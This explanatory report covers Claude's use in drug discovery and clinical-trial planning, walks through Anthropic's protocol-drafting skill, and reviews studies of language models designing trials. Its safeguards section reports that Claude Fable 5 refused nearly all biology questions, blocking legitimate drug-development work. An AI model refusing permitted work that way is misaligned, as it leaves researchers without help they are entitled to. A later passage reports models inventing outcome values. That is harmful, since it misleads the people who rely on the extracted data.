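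BigHat Biosciences, which combines AI with an automated laboratory, tested about 1,010 variants of its molecules in roughly ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the researchers reanalysed the raw data and changed both the experiments and the measures of success. The best variant bound its target more than ten times as strongly as before. One cancer-targeting candidate remained stable at temperatures 18°C higher, and another candidate clumped more than 100 times as slowly. Both properties matter for making and storing a drug. However, BigHat was already using AI and automation, and there was no parallel project without Claude for comparison, so it's impossible to say how much of the improvement was due to Claude.

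Of the other partners, the investment firm The Column Group worked on the earliest decision, which target to pursue. Its new company Pleiades built a Claude skill for judging targets and applied it to 45 target-disease pairs. The remaining two partners, Enveda and Bristol Myers Squibb, used Claude mainly for documents and trial planning.

Anthropic also bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on two rare childhood muscular dystrophies. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate contracts, shipments and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. In under 18 months, one treatment went from an idea to early positive results in mice. Anthropic expects that human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

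Anthropic has also tested Claude's ability to design binders, which are proteins that attach to chosen targets. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude did this for a variety of targets as well as leading human experts, or better. But eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* notes that Claude produced no confirmed binder for one notoriously smooth protein and that binding to another target was weak. Even a protein that binds well needs years of further work, including safety tests and clinical trials, before it can become a medicine.

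### Biology safeguards and the Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic uses automated filters called classifiers to stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons. In September 2026, the company said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support such work, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

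Harmful and legitimate research often involve the same questions. Someone who asks how a toxin enters cells may want to make an antidote or a weapon, and a filter can't reliably distinguish the two from the text alone. Drug developers routinely have to ask about toxicity because they must show regulators how toxic a drug is in animals before testing it in people. A strict filter will therefore block some of their work, but loosening it will let more dangerous requests through.

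Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top public model in mid-2026, started with a very strict filter. When the filter blocked a question, the system could switch to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

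On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The change mainly helped students and people with everyday health questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology and toxicology remained off limits. The news site Forkast added that questions about molecular and drug design still went to the weaker Opus 5 and concluded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional drug development. A subscriber who tried to repeat Divergence Labs' antibody work on Fable 5 that month would probably have got answers from Opus 5.

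The Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to solve this problem by letting trusted organisations use Anthropic's most powerful models under looser restrictions for legitimate biological research. In the documentation for Claude Science, Anthropic defines a "use case" as a research purpose that it has approved for an organisation under the program. The approval tells Anthropic who is asking and why, which a filter can't determine from a single question.

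Anthropic had made exceptions of this kind before the program existed. In 2025, it said its staff vetted some users by hand for access without the usual filters, checking whether the user's organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information. Security matters because an intruder who took over an approved account could gain the same access as the scientists.

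## The protocol-drafting skill, step by step

Anthropic's protocol skill gives Claude a fixed procedure for drafting a trial protocol for a drug or medical device. It is on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the free collection that Anthropic's *Healthcare Marketplace for Claude Code* describes. Scripps AI Enablement's *clinical-trial-protocol*, a short guide to the skill, explains how to install it in Claude Code or upload it to the Claude app.

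The skill is a folder of ten files that users can open and edit. The main instruction file, SKILL.md, sets the order of the steps. Six other files each contain the instructions for one step, and a small Python program calculates how many participants the trial needs. The folder also has a template that shows Claude how to lay out a protocol.

Suppose a sponsor has a new blood-pressure tablet, the fictional BP-17, that has been through Phase 1. The sponsor now wants a 12-week Phase 2 trial comparing it with a placebo. The table shows what Anthropic has Claude do at each step and what the result might look like for BP-17.

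| Step | What Claude does | Main file it saves | Possible content for BP-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects facts about the drug or device | `intervention_metadata.json` | A daily tablet for adults with high blood pressure; Phase 1 results |
| 1 | Searches for similar trials, FDA guidance and published protocols | `01_clinical_research_summary.json` | Five to ten placebo-controlled trials of similar tablets |
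| 2 | Writes sections 1 to 6 and calculates the sample size | `02_protocol_foundation.md` | Aims, 12-week design, who may join, 100 people per group |
| 3 | Writes sections 7 and 8 | `03_protocol_intervention.md` | Dose, matching placebo, when a participant should stop taking the tablets |
| 4 | Writes sections 9 to 12 and assembles a draft | `04_protocol_operations.md` | Blood-pressure readings, side effects, statistics, oversight |
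| 5 | Joins the sections into the final document | `protocol_complete.md` | The whole protocol, with "TBD" wherever the sponsor must add something |

### Collecting facts and searching for precedents

Claude starts by showing a menu with three choices: research only, a full protocol, or exit. It then waits for the user to pick one.

In Step 0, Claude asks what the drug or device is and what it treats. The user can also supply long documents, such as technical specifications or earlier results, which Claude saves for the later steps. If BP-17's sponsor provides the Phase 1 report, Claude can draw on the doses people tolerated and the side effects they had. If the sponsor writes only "a tablet for high blood pressure", Claude has to base most of the protocol on other companies' drugs. Scripps AI Enablement's *Draft a Phase 2/3 clinical-trial protocol from an indication brief* recommends naming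 the drug, the disease, the phase and the expected size of the effect, which largely determines how big the trial will be.

In step 1, Claude first tests its connection to ClinicalTrials.gov, then searches the registry for similar trials and looks up full records by NCT number. It searches the FDA's own databases to find out how the agency has handled similar products. The useful ones for BP-17 are Drugs@FDA, which has approval documents and labels, and the Orange Book, which lists approved drugs and their generic equivalents. Claude uses the Purple Book for biological medicines and, for devices, three databases that correspond to the FDA's main routes to market.

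Anthropic rules out general web searches for this regulatory research. That keeps unreliable websites out of the draft, but it also means Claude probably won't find a European guideline on blood-pressure drugs unless the user supplies it in Step 0.

### Research-only mode

If a user chooses research only, Claude stops after Step 1 and writes a summary. The summary describes the drug and lists the five to ten most similar trials, with each one's phase, status and key findings. It recommends a regulatory route and quotes relevant FDA guidance, with links. It also suggests a study design and primary endpoints, with initial thoughts on the number of participants. Claude then offers to continue to Step 2 without repeating the search.

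Most teams should probably start this way. A short summary with NCT numbers and links is much easier to check than a full protocol. If Claude has picked the wrong precedents for BP-17, such as trials in people whose blood pressure had stayed high despite several other drugs, the team can correct that before the mistake affects the endpoint, the entry criteria and the sample size.

### When the registry server is missing

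If Claude can't reach a registry server in Step 1, it shows an error message with installation instructions and lets the user try again. The skill has no fallback. Anthropic lists the server as required, though at least one website that hosts a copy of the skill calls it optional.

This rule is sensible because it stops Claude from relying on its memory of earlier trials, but it also means a server outage blocks even the research-only mode. An outage matters much less once Step 1 is complete, because the later steps work from saved files. The rule applies only within the skill, so Claude may still draft a protocol without a search in an ordinary chat.

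Anthropic's page for the healthcare collection lists four servers to install alongside its skills, including one for PubMed but none for a trial registry. Someone who installs everything on the page will still get the error and will have to add the ClinicalTrials.gov connector separately. Anthropic also wrote the skill's instructions for a server that users install in the desktop app, and that server's search tool has a slightly different name from the connector's. Claude can probably work out which tool to use from the descriptions, but it's worth watching the connection test the first time.

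### Writing and joining the sections

In Step 2, Claude writes the foundation of the protocol. For BP-17, the main objective might be to test whether the tablet lowers systolic blood pressure (the upper number in a reading) more than a placebo after 12 weeks. The entry criteria might admit adults with a systolic pressure between 140 and 179 mmHg and exclude people who have recently had a stroke. Claude also runs the sample-size program at this stage, although the statistics section comes two steps later.

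Step 3 covers the treatment. In Step 4, Claude writes the sections on measurements, statistics and the running of the trial, combines all twelve sections into a draft, and pauses. Claude shows the design, sample size, primary endpoint and duration under the heading "Protocol complete". The heading is premature, since the sponsor still has to fill in every item marked TBD and nobody has reviewed the draft.

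The menu now lets the user open and read the joined draft, leave and come back later, or go on to Step 5, the last step. In that step, Claude assembles the section files again and saves the result as the final document. If someone corrects BP-17's dose only in the joined draft, the final protocol may still have the old dose, so it's safer to edit the section files.

### How many participants BP-17 needs

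Statistical power is the probability that a trial will produce a statistically significant result if the drug has an effect of a given size. A trial with 90% power will miss such an effect one time in ten. A useful drug can look like a failure if the trial has too few participants, but enrolling too many means the sponsor spends more and gives an unproven drug to more people unnecessarily.

Anthropic's program handles continuous endpoints, such as blood pressure, and binary ones, such as whether a patient reached a target pressure. A trial that measures the time until a heart attack needs a different method. For a continuous endpoint in two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

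n per arm = 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)²σ²/δ²

An arm is one of the groups in the trial. δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the change in blood pressure varies from person to person. The sponsor also chooses α, the accepted risk of a false positive if the drug does nothing, and β, the accepted risk of missing a real effect. Power is 1 − β. The two z-values express these risks as distances along the bell-shaped normal curve. They are 1.96 for a two-sided α of 0.05 and 1.28 for 90% power.

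The formula follows from how much the measured difference between the arms would vary if the trial were repeated many times. The typical size of that variation, the standard error, is σ√(2/n). A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 90% of the trials to pass that threshold, the true difference has to be 1.28 standard errors beyond it. So δ must equal (1.96 + 1.28) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula.

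Suppose BP-17's team expects the tablet to lower blood pressure by 5 mmHg more than the placebo, with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg:

2 × (1.960 + 1.282)² × 10² / 5² = 84.1

The team rounds this up to 85 people per arm. Some participants will drop out, so the sponsor has to recruit more. testflow's *Sample size API reference*, the documentation for a statistics package, divides the number needed by the share expected to stay. With 15% dropout, that gives 85 / 0.85 = 100 per arm, or 200 in total. Adding 15% to 85 would give only 98 per arm, of whom about 83 would finish.

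A statistician's software may give 86 instead of 85, because many programs use the t distribution, which accounts for the trial having to estimate σ from its own data. A difference of one is negligible compared with the effect of an error in the assumptions, which the next table shows.

| True difference | Standard deviation | Needed per arm for 90% power, before dropout | Power with 85 per arm |
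|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mmHg | 10 mmHg | 85 | 90% |
| 5 mmHg | 12 mmHg | 122 | 78% |
| 4 mmHg | 10 mmHg | 132 | 74% |
| 4 mmHg | 12 mmHg | 190 | 58% |
| 3 mmHg | 10 mmHg | 234 | 50% |

With 85 people per arm and a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the measured difference must be at least about 3.0 mmHg to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 4 mmHg, the result will fall below 3.0 by chance in about a quarter of trials. To get back to 90% power, the sponsor would need 132 people per arm, or 156 after allowing for dropout, which adds 112 participants across the two arms.

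The program would give no warning of this. If someone enters 5 and 10, it will correctly return 85, even if the drug's real effect is 4. Anthropic labels the program "validated", but validation can only show that it does the arithmetic properly.

The assumptions have to come from elsewhere, and *Sample size calculators for your clinical research*, a website for trial planners, notes that researchers who have to estimate them often go back to earlier studies. When Claude runs the skill, it gets those studies from the Step 1 summary, which can be misleading. Gaps in the registry's posted results could make δ too large. The standard deviation in a record might also describe people's blood pressure at a single visit, whereas the calculation needs the standard deviation of the change in blood pressure. The two can differ a good deal, and a summary that gives only "SD 10" doesn't show which one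 it is.

Choosing δ is also partly a medical judgement. Scripps AI Enablement calls for the expected effect, while the calculator website calls for a clinically significant one, large enough to matter to patients. If doctors would still want to prescribe BP-17 when it beats the placebo by only 4 mmHg, the team should plan for 4, even if it hopes for 5. Claude can explain the consequences of each option, but the sponsor's doctors and statisticians should choose.

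### What the skill saves and what it throws away

After each step, Claude saves its work in a folder called waypoints. If the user closes the program halfway through, Claude can find the last completed step and continue from there. Users can also open and edit the files.

Under Anthropic's instructions, each step reads only the saved files and ignores the earlier conversation. If a statistician types "use a standard deviation of 12" into the chat after Step 2, the correction may not reach Step 4 unless Claude or the user also changes the file. If a team returns to BP-17 after four months, Claude will skip Step 1 because it is marked as complete, and will miss any trials that have appeared in the meantime. Claude also looks for saved work under the same file names every time, so a sponsor with two drugs should keep their files in separate folders.

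Claude also reads each step's instructions only when that step begins. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and reading all the instructions at the start would use up some of that space. The drawback is that Claude writes the objectives before it has read the instructions for the measurements and statistics. It could write an objective that requires a result at 12 weeks, then schedule the last blood-pressure reading for week 10. Step 5 joins the sections, but Anthropic doesn't describe it as a check for contradictions, so someone has to check the whole protocol for them.

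The riskiest choice is how much Claude discards. It keeps at most the top five to ten results of a search, with key facts, identifiers and a reason of two or three sentences. It drops the raw search results, the lower-ranked trials and the full text of FDA guidance, keeping only excerpts and citations from the guidance. The saved research file has to cover the trials, the guidance and the recommendations in at most about 15 kilobytes, or very roughly 2,500 words.

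For BP-17, that could easily leave out something important. Some trials measure blood pressure at a clinic, while others use a cuff that people wear for 24 hours. The two methods can give different average effects and standard deviations. If Claude records each trial's endpoint as "change in systolic blood pressure", it may combine results from both methods without noticing. Similarly, an excerpt from FDA guidance may include a recommendation but omit the exception two paragraphs later. The eleventh trial on the list may have failed for a reason that also applies to BP-17.

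Claude keeps the NCT numbers, so the team can reopen the full records. The team can also ask for the complete list of matches before Claude ranks them, and supply any crucial guidance in Step 0. Current models can handle far more text than this, so an organisation that values completeness over speed could reasonably change the instructions to keep 30 trials and the full guidance.

### The NIH-FDA template and ICH M11

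Anthropic bases the skill's protocols on guidelines from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The twelve sections closely match the *NIH-FDA Phase 2 and 3 IND/IDE Clinical Trial Protocol Template* (2017), which has 11 numbered sections and opens with an unnumbered statement that the trial will comply with the rules. If that statement counts as section 1, the skill's three groups of sections fit the template's topics. Sections 1 to 6 end with the trial population, 7 and 8 cover the treatment and what happens when a participant stops it, and 9 to 12 contain the rest.

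The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards, adopted an international alternative, a protocol template known as M11, on 19 November 2025. ICH's *Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonised Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2025) explains that no such standard existed before, and that differences between sponsors' protocols made them harder to search and review. Anthropic released its skill less than two months later, and the skill's main instruction file doesn't mention M11.

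M11 took effect in the European Union on 11 June 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M11 Clinical electronic structured harmonised protocol (CeSHarP)* (2025). The FDA issued the final US version, *M11 Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonized Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2026), in May 2026. It is a recommendation, and sponsors may use another format that meets the legal requirements. One passage still refers to the template as a draft from June 2025, although the FDA published the final template at the same time. China was preparing to adopt M11 and invited comments until 12 July 2026, according to Freyr's *China ICH M11 electronic structured clinical protocol guidelines open for public consultation*.

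| | NIH-FDA template | ICH M11 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Phase 2 and 3 trials that the NIH funds, of drugs or devices | Drug trials in every phase; devices only as part of a product developed as a drug |
| Numbered sections | 11 | 14 |
| Aims of the trial | Objectives and endpoints | Objectives and estimands |
| Side effects | Part of the section on assessments | A separate section |
| Headings | Keep every section, in the same order | Keep the main headings exactly as written and add none |
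| Electronic version | None | A technical specification for exchanging protocols as data |

The most important scientific difference is the estimand, a precise definition of the treatment effect that a trial sets out to measure. Suppose some people in the placebo group have dangerously high blood pressure, and their doctors prescribe another drug to lower it. The placebo group then looks better than it would have otherwise. The sponsor could compare all participants regardless of extra medication, or estimate what would have happened without it. The first approach will probably show a smaller benefit for BP-17. Both are legitimate, but they measure different effects and may require different sample sizes.

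M11 requires the sponsor to define this in the section on objectives and use the same definition in the statistics. The NIH-FDA template has a place to describe rescue medicine but no heading for estimands. The idea was still new to trial guidelines in 2017, and the template lists only a concept paper on it. Claude may well raise the issue anyway, but the older template makes it easier to leave out.

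Under the FDA's version of the M11 template, the sponsor also has to justify the assumptions behind the sample size, give enough detail for someone else to reproduce the calculation, and show how the number would change if the assumptions were wrong. For BP-17, a table like the one above would cover the last requirement. Any user of the skill can ask Claude for such a table, whichever template they choose.

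The skill's output is further from the electronic side of M11. The European Medicines Agency's 302-page technical specification defines each item in a protocol as a data field, sometimes with a list of permitted values. This should let a sponsor send a protocol to a regulator or registry without anyone retyping it. Manent's presentation from the agency, *ICH M11 Tools for clinical protocols*, says the ICH is preparing guidance on the exchange format and expects the standard to support advanced uses of AI. Claude's final protocol is a text file in Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and lists. It would lack the structured data even if it used M11's headings.

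Following the M11 template doesn't guarantee a good protocol, and the ICH specifically notes that the template doesn't explain how to design a trial. A protocol for BP-17 could follow every heading and still specify too few participants.

### Using an organisation's own template

Many sponsors already have a protocol template. They can use it with the skill by saving it as a Markdown file in the `assets` folder, where Claude looks for templates automatically. It makes sense to remove the folder's original template at the same time, so that Claude doesn't have to choose between two.

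For a template with a similar structure, that may be enough. M11 takes more work because the skill's instructions divide the protocol into sections 1 to 6, 7 to 8 and 9 to 12, while M11 has 14 sections and puts the treatment in section 6. The organisation would also have to rewrite the step files. Otherwise, Claude might put material under the wrong heading or leave out the last two sections.

A plain Markdown file also loses the M11 template's colours, which distinguish wording that belongs in every protocol (black), optional text (blue) and instructions that the writer should delete (red). Unless someone replaces the colours with labels, Claude may treat an optional sentence as compulsory or leave an instruction in the finished protocol.

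### The required reviews, and why Anthropic calls it a sample

The healthcare collection's page describes the skill's protocols as "FDA/NIH-compliant". The skill's own disclaimers are much more cautious. In them, Anthropic calls the output preliminary and requires several reviews before a sponsor goes ahead with a trial:

- A biostatistician must review the protocol and validate the sample size.
- The sponsor must meet the FDA, in a pre-IND meeting for a drug or a similar meeting for a device.
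- An ethics board must review and approve the trial.
- The sponsor must involve clinical experts and a regulatory consultant.
- Lawyers must review the protocol and the consent form, which the skill doesn't write.
- Investigators at the sites must give their views.
- The sponsor must complete every item marked TBD.

These people would look for different problems in BP-17's draft. The biostatistician would ask where the 5 mmHg came from, and the FDA might object to the endpoint. A site investigator might point out that few patients with jobs will come to the clinic every week for three months. Claude would have trouble finding that in a registry record. Problems like this lead to slow recruitment and later amendments.

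Anthropic's *Learn Claude with hands-on tutorials* lists the tool as the "Clinical Trial Protocol Draft Generation sample skill". *How to use the prior auth review sample skill with Claude*, Anthropic's tutorial for a tool that helps insurers review treatment requests, describes a sample skill as a starting point that users customise for their own purposes. That description also suits the protocol skill, because Anthropic can't know a sponsor's standard wording, preferred endpoints or rules for approving documents, and it has set limits, such as the maximum of ten trials, that may not suit every disease.

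The main file also gives two names for the Step 5 instructions, and its opening lines call for a yes-or-no confirmation where the later text has a three-way menu. Claude can probably work around both inconsistencies, but a company with strict quality controls would want to fix them. The company should also record which version of the skill produced each draft, since Anthropic or a colleague may change the instructions later. A good test would be to give the adapted skill the background to one of the company's finished trials and have the original team compare the draft with the protocol they used, including the changes they made after enrolment began.

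## How well language models design trials and write protocols

In a good test of the protocol skill, Claude and experienced medical writers would work from the same brief, and experts would grade the drafts without knowing who wrote them. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The evidence so far comes from tests of related abilities, a few studies in which language models drafted or reviewed parts of a protocol, and statements from companies that use Claude.

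### Anthropic's test results

When Anthropic announced the January expansion, it cited two test results for Claude Opus 4.5, its newest model at the time. MedCalc tests medical calculations, and Claude could write and run Python code to do the arithmetic. MedAgentBench, developed by Stanford researchers, tests whether a model can find information and complete tasks in a simulated hospital record system.

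The scores were 92.3% and 61.3%, but sources differ on which score belongs to which test. Buntz gives 92.3% for MedCalc, the calculation test. A news report by TokenRing (2026) gives that figure for MedAgentBench, and Wizwand's *Medical Calculation on MedCalc Bench Company eval*, a page that collects test results, lists 61.3% for MedCalc. The second version is probably right because two sources fit it. In that case, Claude got nearly four in ten calculations wrong even with code to help. Buntz considered even one error in 13 too many, because hospitals do these calculations with software that is expected to make almost none.

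Anthropic also said that Opus 4.5 gave more correct answers than earlier Claude models on the company's honesty tests. Anthropic saw this as progress against hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement or invented reference as fact.

High scores on hospital tasks may not carry over to harder ones. *PhysicianBench*, a newer Stanford test by Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, gives an agent jobs such as finding a patient's cholesterol results and heart scan, working out the risk of heart disease, and ordering the right drug. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7% of the tasks on a single try, but only 18% in all three of its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% on a single try.

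None of Anthropic's tests asked Claude to write a clinical trial protocol. At the October 2025 launch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 on Protocol QA, compared with 0.79 for humans and 0.74 for the earlier Sonnet 4. Anthropic describes Protocol QA as a test of laboratory protocols, which are instructions for experiments. A model can answer questions about how long to heat a sample without being able to work out how many patients a trial needs.

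### Choosing the design of a first cancer trial

*TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can choose the statistical design for a Phase 1 cancer trial, in which investigators usually raise the dose step by step. The design sets the rules for raising, repeating or lowering the dose. In the traditional 3+3 design, three patients take a dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three take a higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and if two or more do, the dose is too high. A newer method, the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), compares the share of patients with serious side effects against limits that statisticians set in advance.

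Comparing a model's answers with the designs of real trials is no longer a good way to mark them, because many older designs are out of date. Cancer trials used to look for the highest dose patients could tolerate. Under an initiative called Project Optimus, the FDA now asks sponsors to consider both safety and benefit when they choose a dose.

The researchers therefore turned experts' reasoning into a decision tree. Its branches depend on whether the trial is meant to find a dose, whether the aim is the highest tolerable dose or the best one, whether the trial varies one drug or a combination, and whether side effects might appear late. Each path ends in a class of suitable designs. The researchers applied the tree to 617 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov that had a published paper and a posted protocol, and experienced statisticians reviewed the results. A model got credit for any design in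 the right class, so 3+3 and BOIN usually counted as the same answer.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, three OpenAI models (GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120b) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They removed the original design and the results from the models' input, then varied how much other information each model received. The table shows how often each model's output matched the reference.

| Information provided | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 | o3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Average balanced accuracy |
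|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and aims | 24.8% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 48.2% | 74.9% | 22.5% |
| The above, plus details from the protocol | 59.8% | 55.2% | 60.1% | 55.4% | 76.7% | 30.7% |
| The above, plus facts the researchers had inferred | 90.7% | 86.0% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 53.1% |
| Background, protocol details and the decision tree | 83.8% | 63.9% | 65.3% | 62.0% | 82.3% | 54.7% |
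| All of these | 95.5% | 89.5% | 79.4% | 82.9% | 86.4% | 72.8% |

Llama's lead in the first two rows is misleading. The right answer for 425 of the 617 trials, or 69%, is a standard single-drug design, so a program that always gave this answer would beat every model except Llama in those rows. Llama probably did well there by favouring the common answer. To correct for this, the last column averages the scores for each class of design, so rare designs count as much as common ones. On that measure, Llama scored only 21.9% in the first row.

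Balanced accuracy has its own weakness in this test because two of the designs are the right answer for only one trial each. One lucky guess can therefore raise a model's score by 14 percentage points or more, so it's safer to read the two measures together. Both measures improved for all five models when the models received the inferred facts or the decision tree.

Most of the errors concerned late side effects. If investigators must watch each patient for 28 days and a new patient joins every seven, four patients could join before the first has finished. In that case, the reference recommends a version of BOIN that can use incomplete results, unless the protocol specifies otherwise. Ordinary BOIN is enough if patients join only every 14 days, or if the protocol requires waiting the full 28 days for every patient before the dose goes up. A model has to find the observation period, estimate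 how fast patients will join, and notice any rule about waiting. The models disagreed with the reference on this question 26% of the time when they had the tree but not the inferred facts, and still disagreed 12% of the time when they had both.

The models also had trouble with drug combinations. When a trial adds a new drug to a fixed dose of a standard one, there is only one dose to find, but a model may recommend a design for finding two. The models also recognised only 20% to 45% of the real combination trials. The researchers found this step difficult too. They first classed 51 trials as combinations, and the experts moved 31 of those to the single-drug group.

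Once Claude had the protocol details, adding the inferred facts raised its agreement from 59.8% to 90.7%, while adding the decision tree alone raised it to 83.8%. Claude is apparently good at choosing a design once someone has worked out what kind of trial it is, but much less reliable at working that out itself. The decision tree's result is encouraging for Agent Skills in general, since a skill is also a written procedure. But the protocol skill uses a template for Phase 2 and 3 trials, and its calculator compares two groups, so a sponsor planning a first cancer trial would have to add something like this tree.

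### What a rule-based reference can show

Tang and colleagues stress that no model matched the reference, but the reference is right by definition, so matching it would take a score of 100%. They don't report how statisticians would score with the same information, and it's quite possible that good ones would also fall well short.

A rule-based reference helps find the step where a model goes wrong, which a grade for the final answer alone would not reveal, and it applies the same standard to every trial. It can't show that the recommended design is the best one. Tang and colleagues describe it as one expert workflow and "not a unique clinical gold standard". For simplicity, they assumed that no trial could draw on useful earlier data about its drug. The tree also leaves out some well-known designs, such as the rolling six, so a model that chose one would get no credit even if a statistician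 could defend the choice.

The reference also recommends BOIN for 59% of the trials, and one of the researchers, Ying Yuan, helped invent it. This is only a minor weakness in the test, since the FDA formally recognised the method in 2021 and models could get credit for several alternatives. Still, a second team with different preferences might draw a different tree. Statisticians could settle some of these disagreements by simulating thousands of trials under each design and counting how often it finds the right dose and how many patients it harms.

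For the last row of the table, the models had both the rules and most of the facts that produced the reference answers. Claude's 95.5% therefore shows that it can follow expert rules accurately, which is a narrower skill than designing a trial. The second row better indicates how models perform when a user pastes in a draft and asks for a design. Newer models may do better, since four of the five tested date from 2025 and the researchers didn't test Claude Fable 5.

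### Sample sizes, doses and endpoints

In *DeepEvidence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their AI agent of the same name, which searches linked biomedical databases, on three other planning decisions. They compared it with two other agents, ToolUniverse and Biomni, running all three on GPT-5, and with language models that could search the literature.

| Task | DeepEvidence | ToolUniverse | Biomni | Language models with literature search |
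|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the sample size | 68% | 32% | 20% | 24% |
| Choose a dosing plan for a drug combination | 52% | 28% | 36% | 20% |
| Identify plausible surrogate endpoints (F1 score) | 73.3% | 61.9% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

A surrogate endpoint is used in place of an outcome that takes longer to measure. For example, tumour shrinkage may be used in place of survival. The F1 score combines the share of a model's chosen endpoints that are correct with the share of all correct endpoints that the model chose.

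ToolUniverse does much worse here than in its own developers' tests, where it improved Claude's answers. The results are compatible because the developers' tests mostly involved looking things up, while a dosing plan requires weighing old evidence about both drugs. Wang and colleagues also wrote the questions used here, and developers tend to write tests that suit their own system. Even so, their system, DeepEvidence, got nearly half of the dosing questions wrong.

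The sample-size scores are surprisingly low, given that the questions included the statistical assumptions. According to Wang and colleagues, the weaker agents searched only briefly or tried to work out the sample size without gathering evidence. Anthropic's decision to have a small program do this arithmetic looks wise.

### A lung cancer trial drafted with the protocol skill

*Vibe Medicine* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how clinicians might direct AI agents in plain language, includes an example that uses the protocol skill. The researchers used a collection of more than 1,000 medical skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. In the example, they combined the protocol skill with two ToolUniverse skills to plan a Phase 2 trial in advanced lung cancer with mutations in the *EGFR* gene. The planned trial centred on osimertinib, an existing drug for that disease.

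The result was an outline that specified the patients and suggested grouping them by mutation type, previous treatment, spread to the brain or spinal cord, and resistance to earlier drugs. It proposed osimertinib as the standard for comparison, and its secondary endpoints included survival and tumour DNA in the blood. All of this is sensible, but most of it would occur to a lung cancer specialist.

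The outline leaves open the hardest choice, the primary endpoint. It offers either the share of patients whose tumours shrink or progression-free survival, which is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. These would lead to different trials, since progression-free survival usually takes longer to measure. The skill's sample-size program can handle tumour shrinkage, a yes-or-no result, but not progression-free survival. The paper gives no sample size for either.

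Wu and colleagues also don't make clear how much of the software ran. They list what the workflow would use "under ideal conditions": Open Targets, two databases of genetic variants, DrugBank, ClinicalTrials.gov and a protocol generator. But they say they produced the outline from the workflow's instructions, review articles, some osimertinib trials from the registry and the protocol skill's guidance on structure. For the paper's muscle disease example, they name the tools they called and describe the results. They give no such record for the lung cancer trial, so a reader can't tell whether the agent checked how common the mutations are or relied on the reviews.

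The paper reports no expert rating of the outline and no comparison with a real protocol. The researchers also chose lung cancer partly because the skill collection already used it as an example. The paper shows that someone can combine these skills to get a plausible plan, but not how good the plan is.

### Earlier studies of drafting

Studies of older models did include grading. *Clinical Trials Protocol Authoring using LLMs* (2024), an early paper on GPT-4, called the AI-written sections "a significant leap forward". In *From RAGs to riches* (2024), Markey and colleagues found that GPT-4's drafts scored 40% or less for clinical reasoning and use of references. Those scores rose to about 80% when the system first looked up regulatory guidance and registry data. This supports the protocol skill's requirement that Claude search before it writes.

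In *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design*, Jin, Ong and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo basic information about 20 late-stage trials and asked it to fill in the rest of each design. Ten of the trials were published and ten were newly registered, all too recent for the model to have seen in training. A pharmacist and an anaesthetist compared its answers with the real designs, and 72% matched overall.

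That average combines high scores on the easy parts with much lower scores on the hard ones. The model matched 93% of the treatment details and 88% of the recruitment details, but the prompt already included the treatment, and "recruitment" covered only the participants' sex and age. It matched 55% of the details for eligibility criteria and 53% for outcome measures, which are the parts where a protocol writer most needs help.

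The eligibility scoring was generous because the researchers counted how many of the model's criteria matched the real ones, without penalizing it for criteria it left out. A draft could score 100% and still fail to exclude patients with kidney disease from a trial of a drug that harms the kidneys. The scoring was also harsh, because a criterion that differs from the original may be just as good. The clinicians gave the model's designs scores close to those of the real trials for safety, accuracy and other qualities.

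More guidance also seems to help models write eligibility criteria. *POET* (2026) describes a system that first identifies which aspects the criteria should cover, then has a language model write the criteria. In the paper's tests, guided drafts consistently scored better than unguided ones.

A draft also depends on the model reading earlier studies correctly. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that a single model extracted data from papers with about 80% accuracy. Accuracy reached 94% on items where two different models agreed. In one of the studies, models invented 5.2% of outcome values instead of reporting them as missing. A team that plans a trial around a few earlier studies could have a second model extract the same figures and check any disagreements by hand.

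### Can a model review a protocol?

Reviewing may be a better use of these models than drafting, since a mistake in a review does less harm if people still read the whole document. Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025), in *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the protocols and statistical plans of 15 trials. The documents for a typical trial totaled 178 pages. The model correctly identified basic facts such as the disease, sample size and primary endpoint 95% of the time.

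Its accuracy fell to 80% when the researchers used ClinicalTrials.gov as the answer key, mainly because records of finished trials show actual enrollment rather than the sponsor's planned enrollment. One trial was planned for about 50 participants and enrolled 38. The same difference could mislead anyone who uses Claude's registry connector to look for typical sample sizes.

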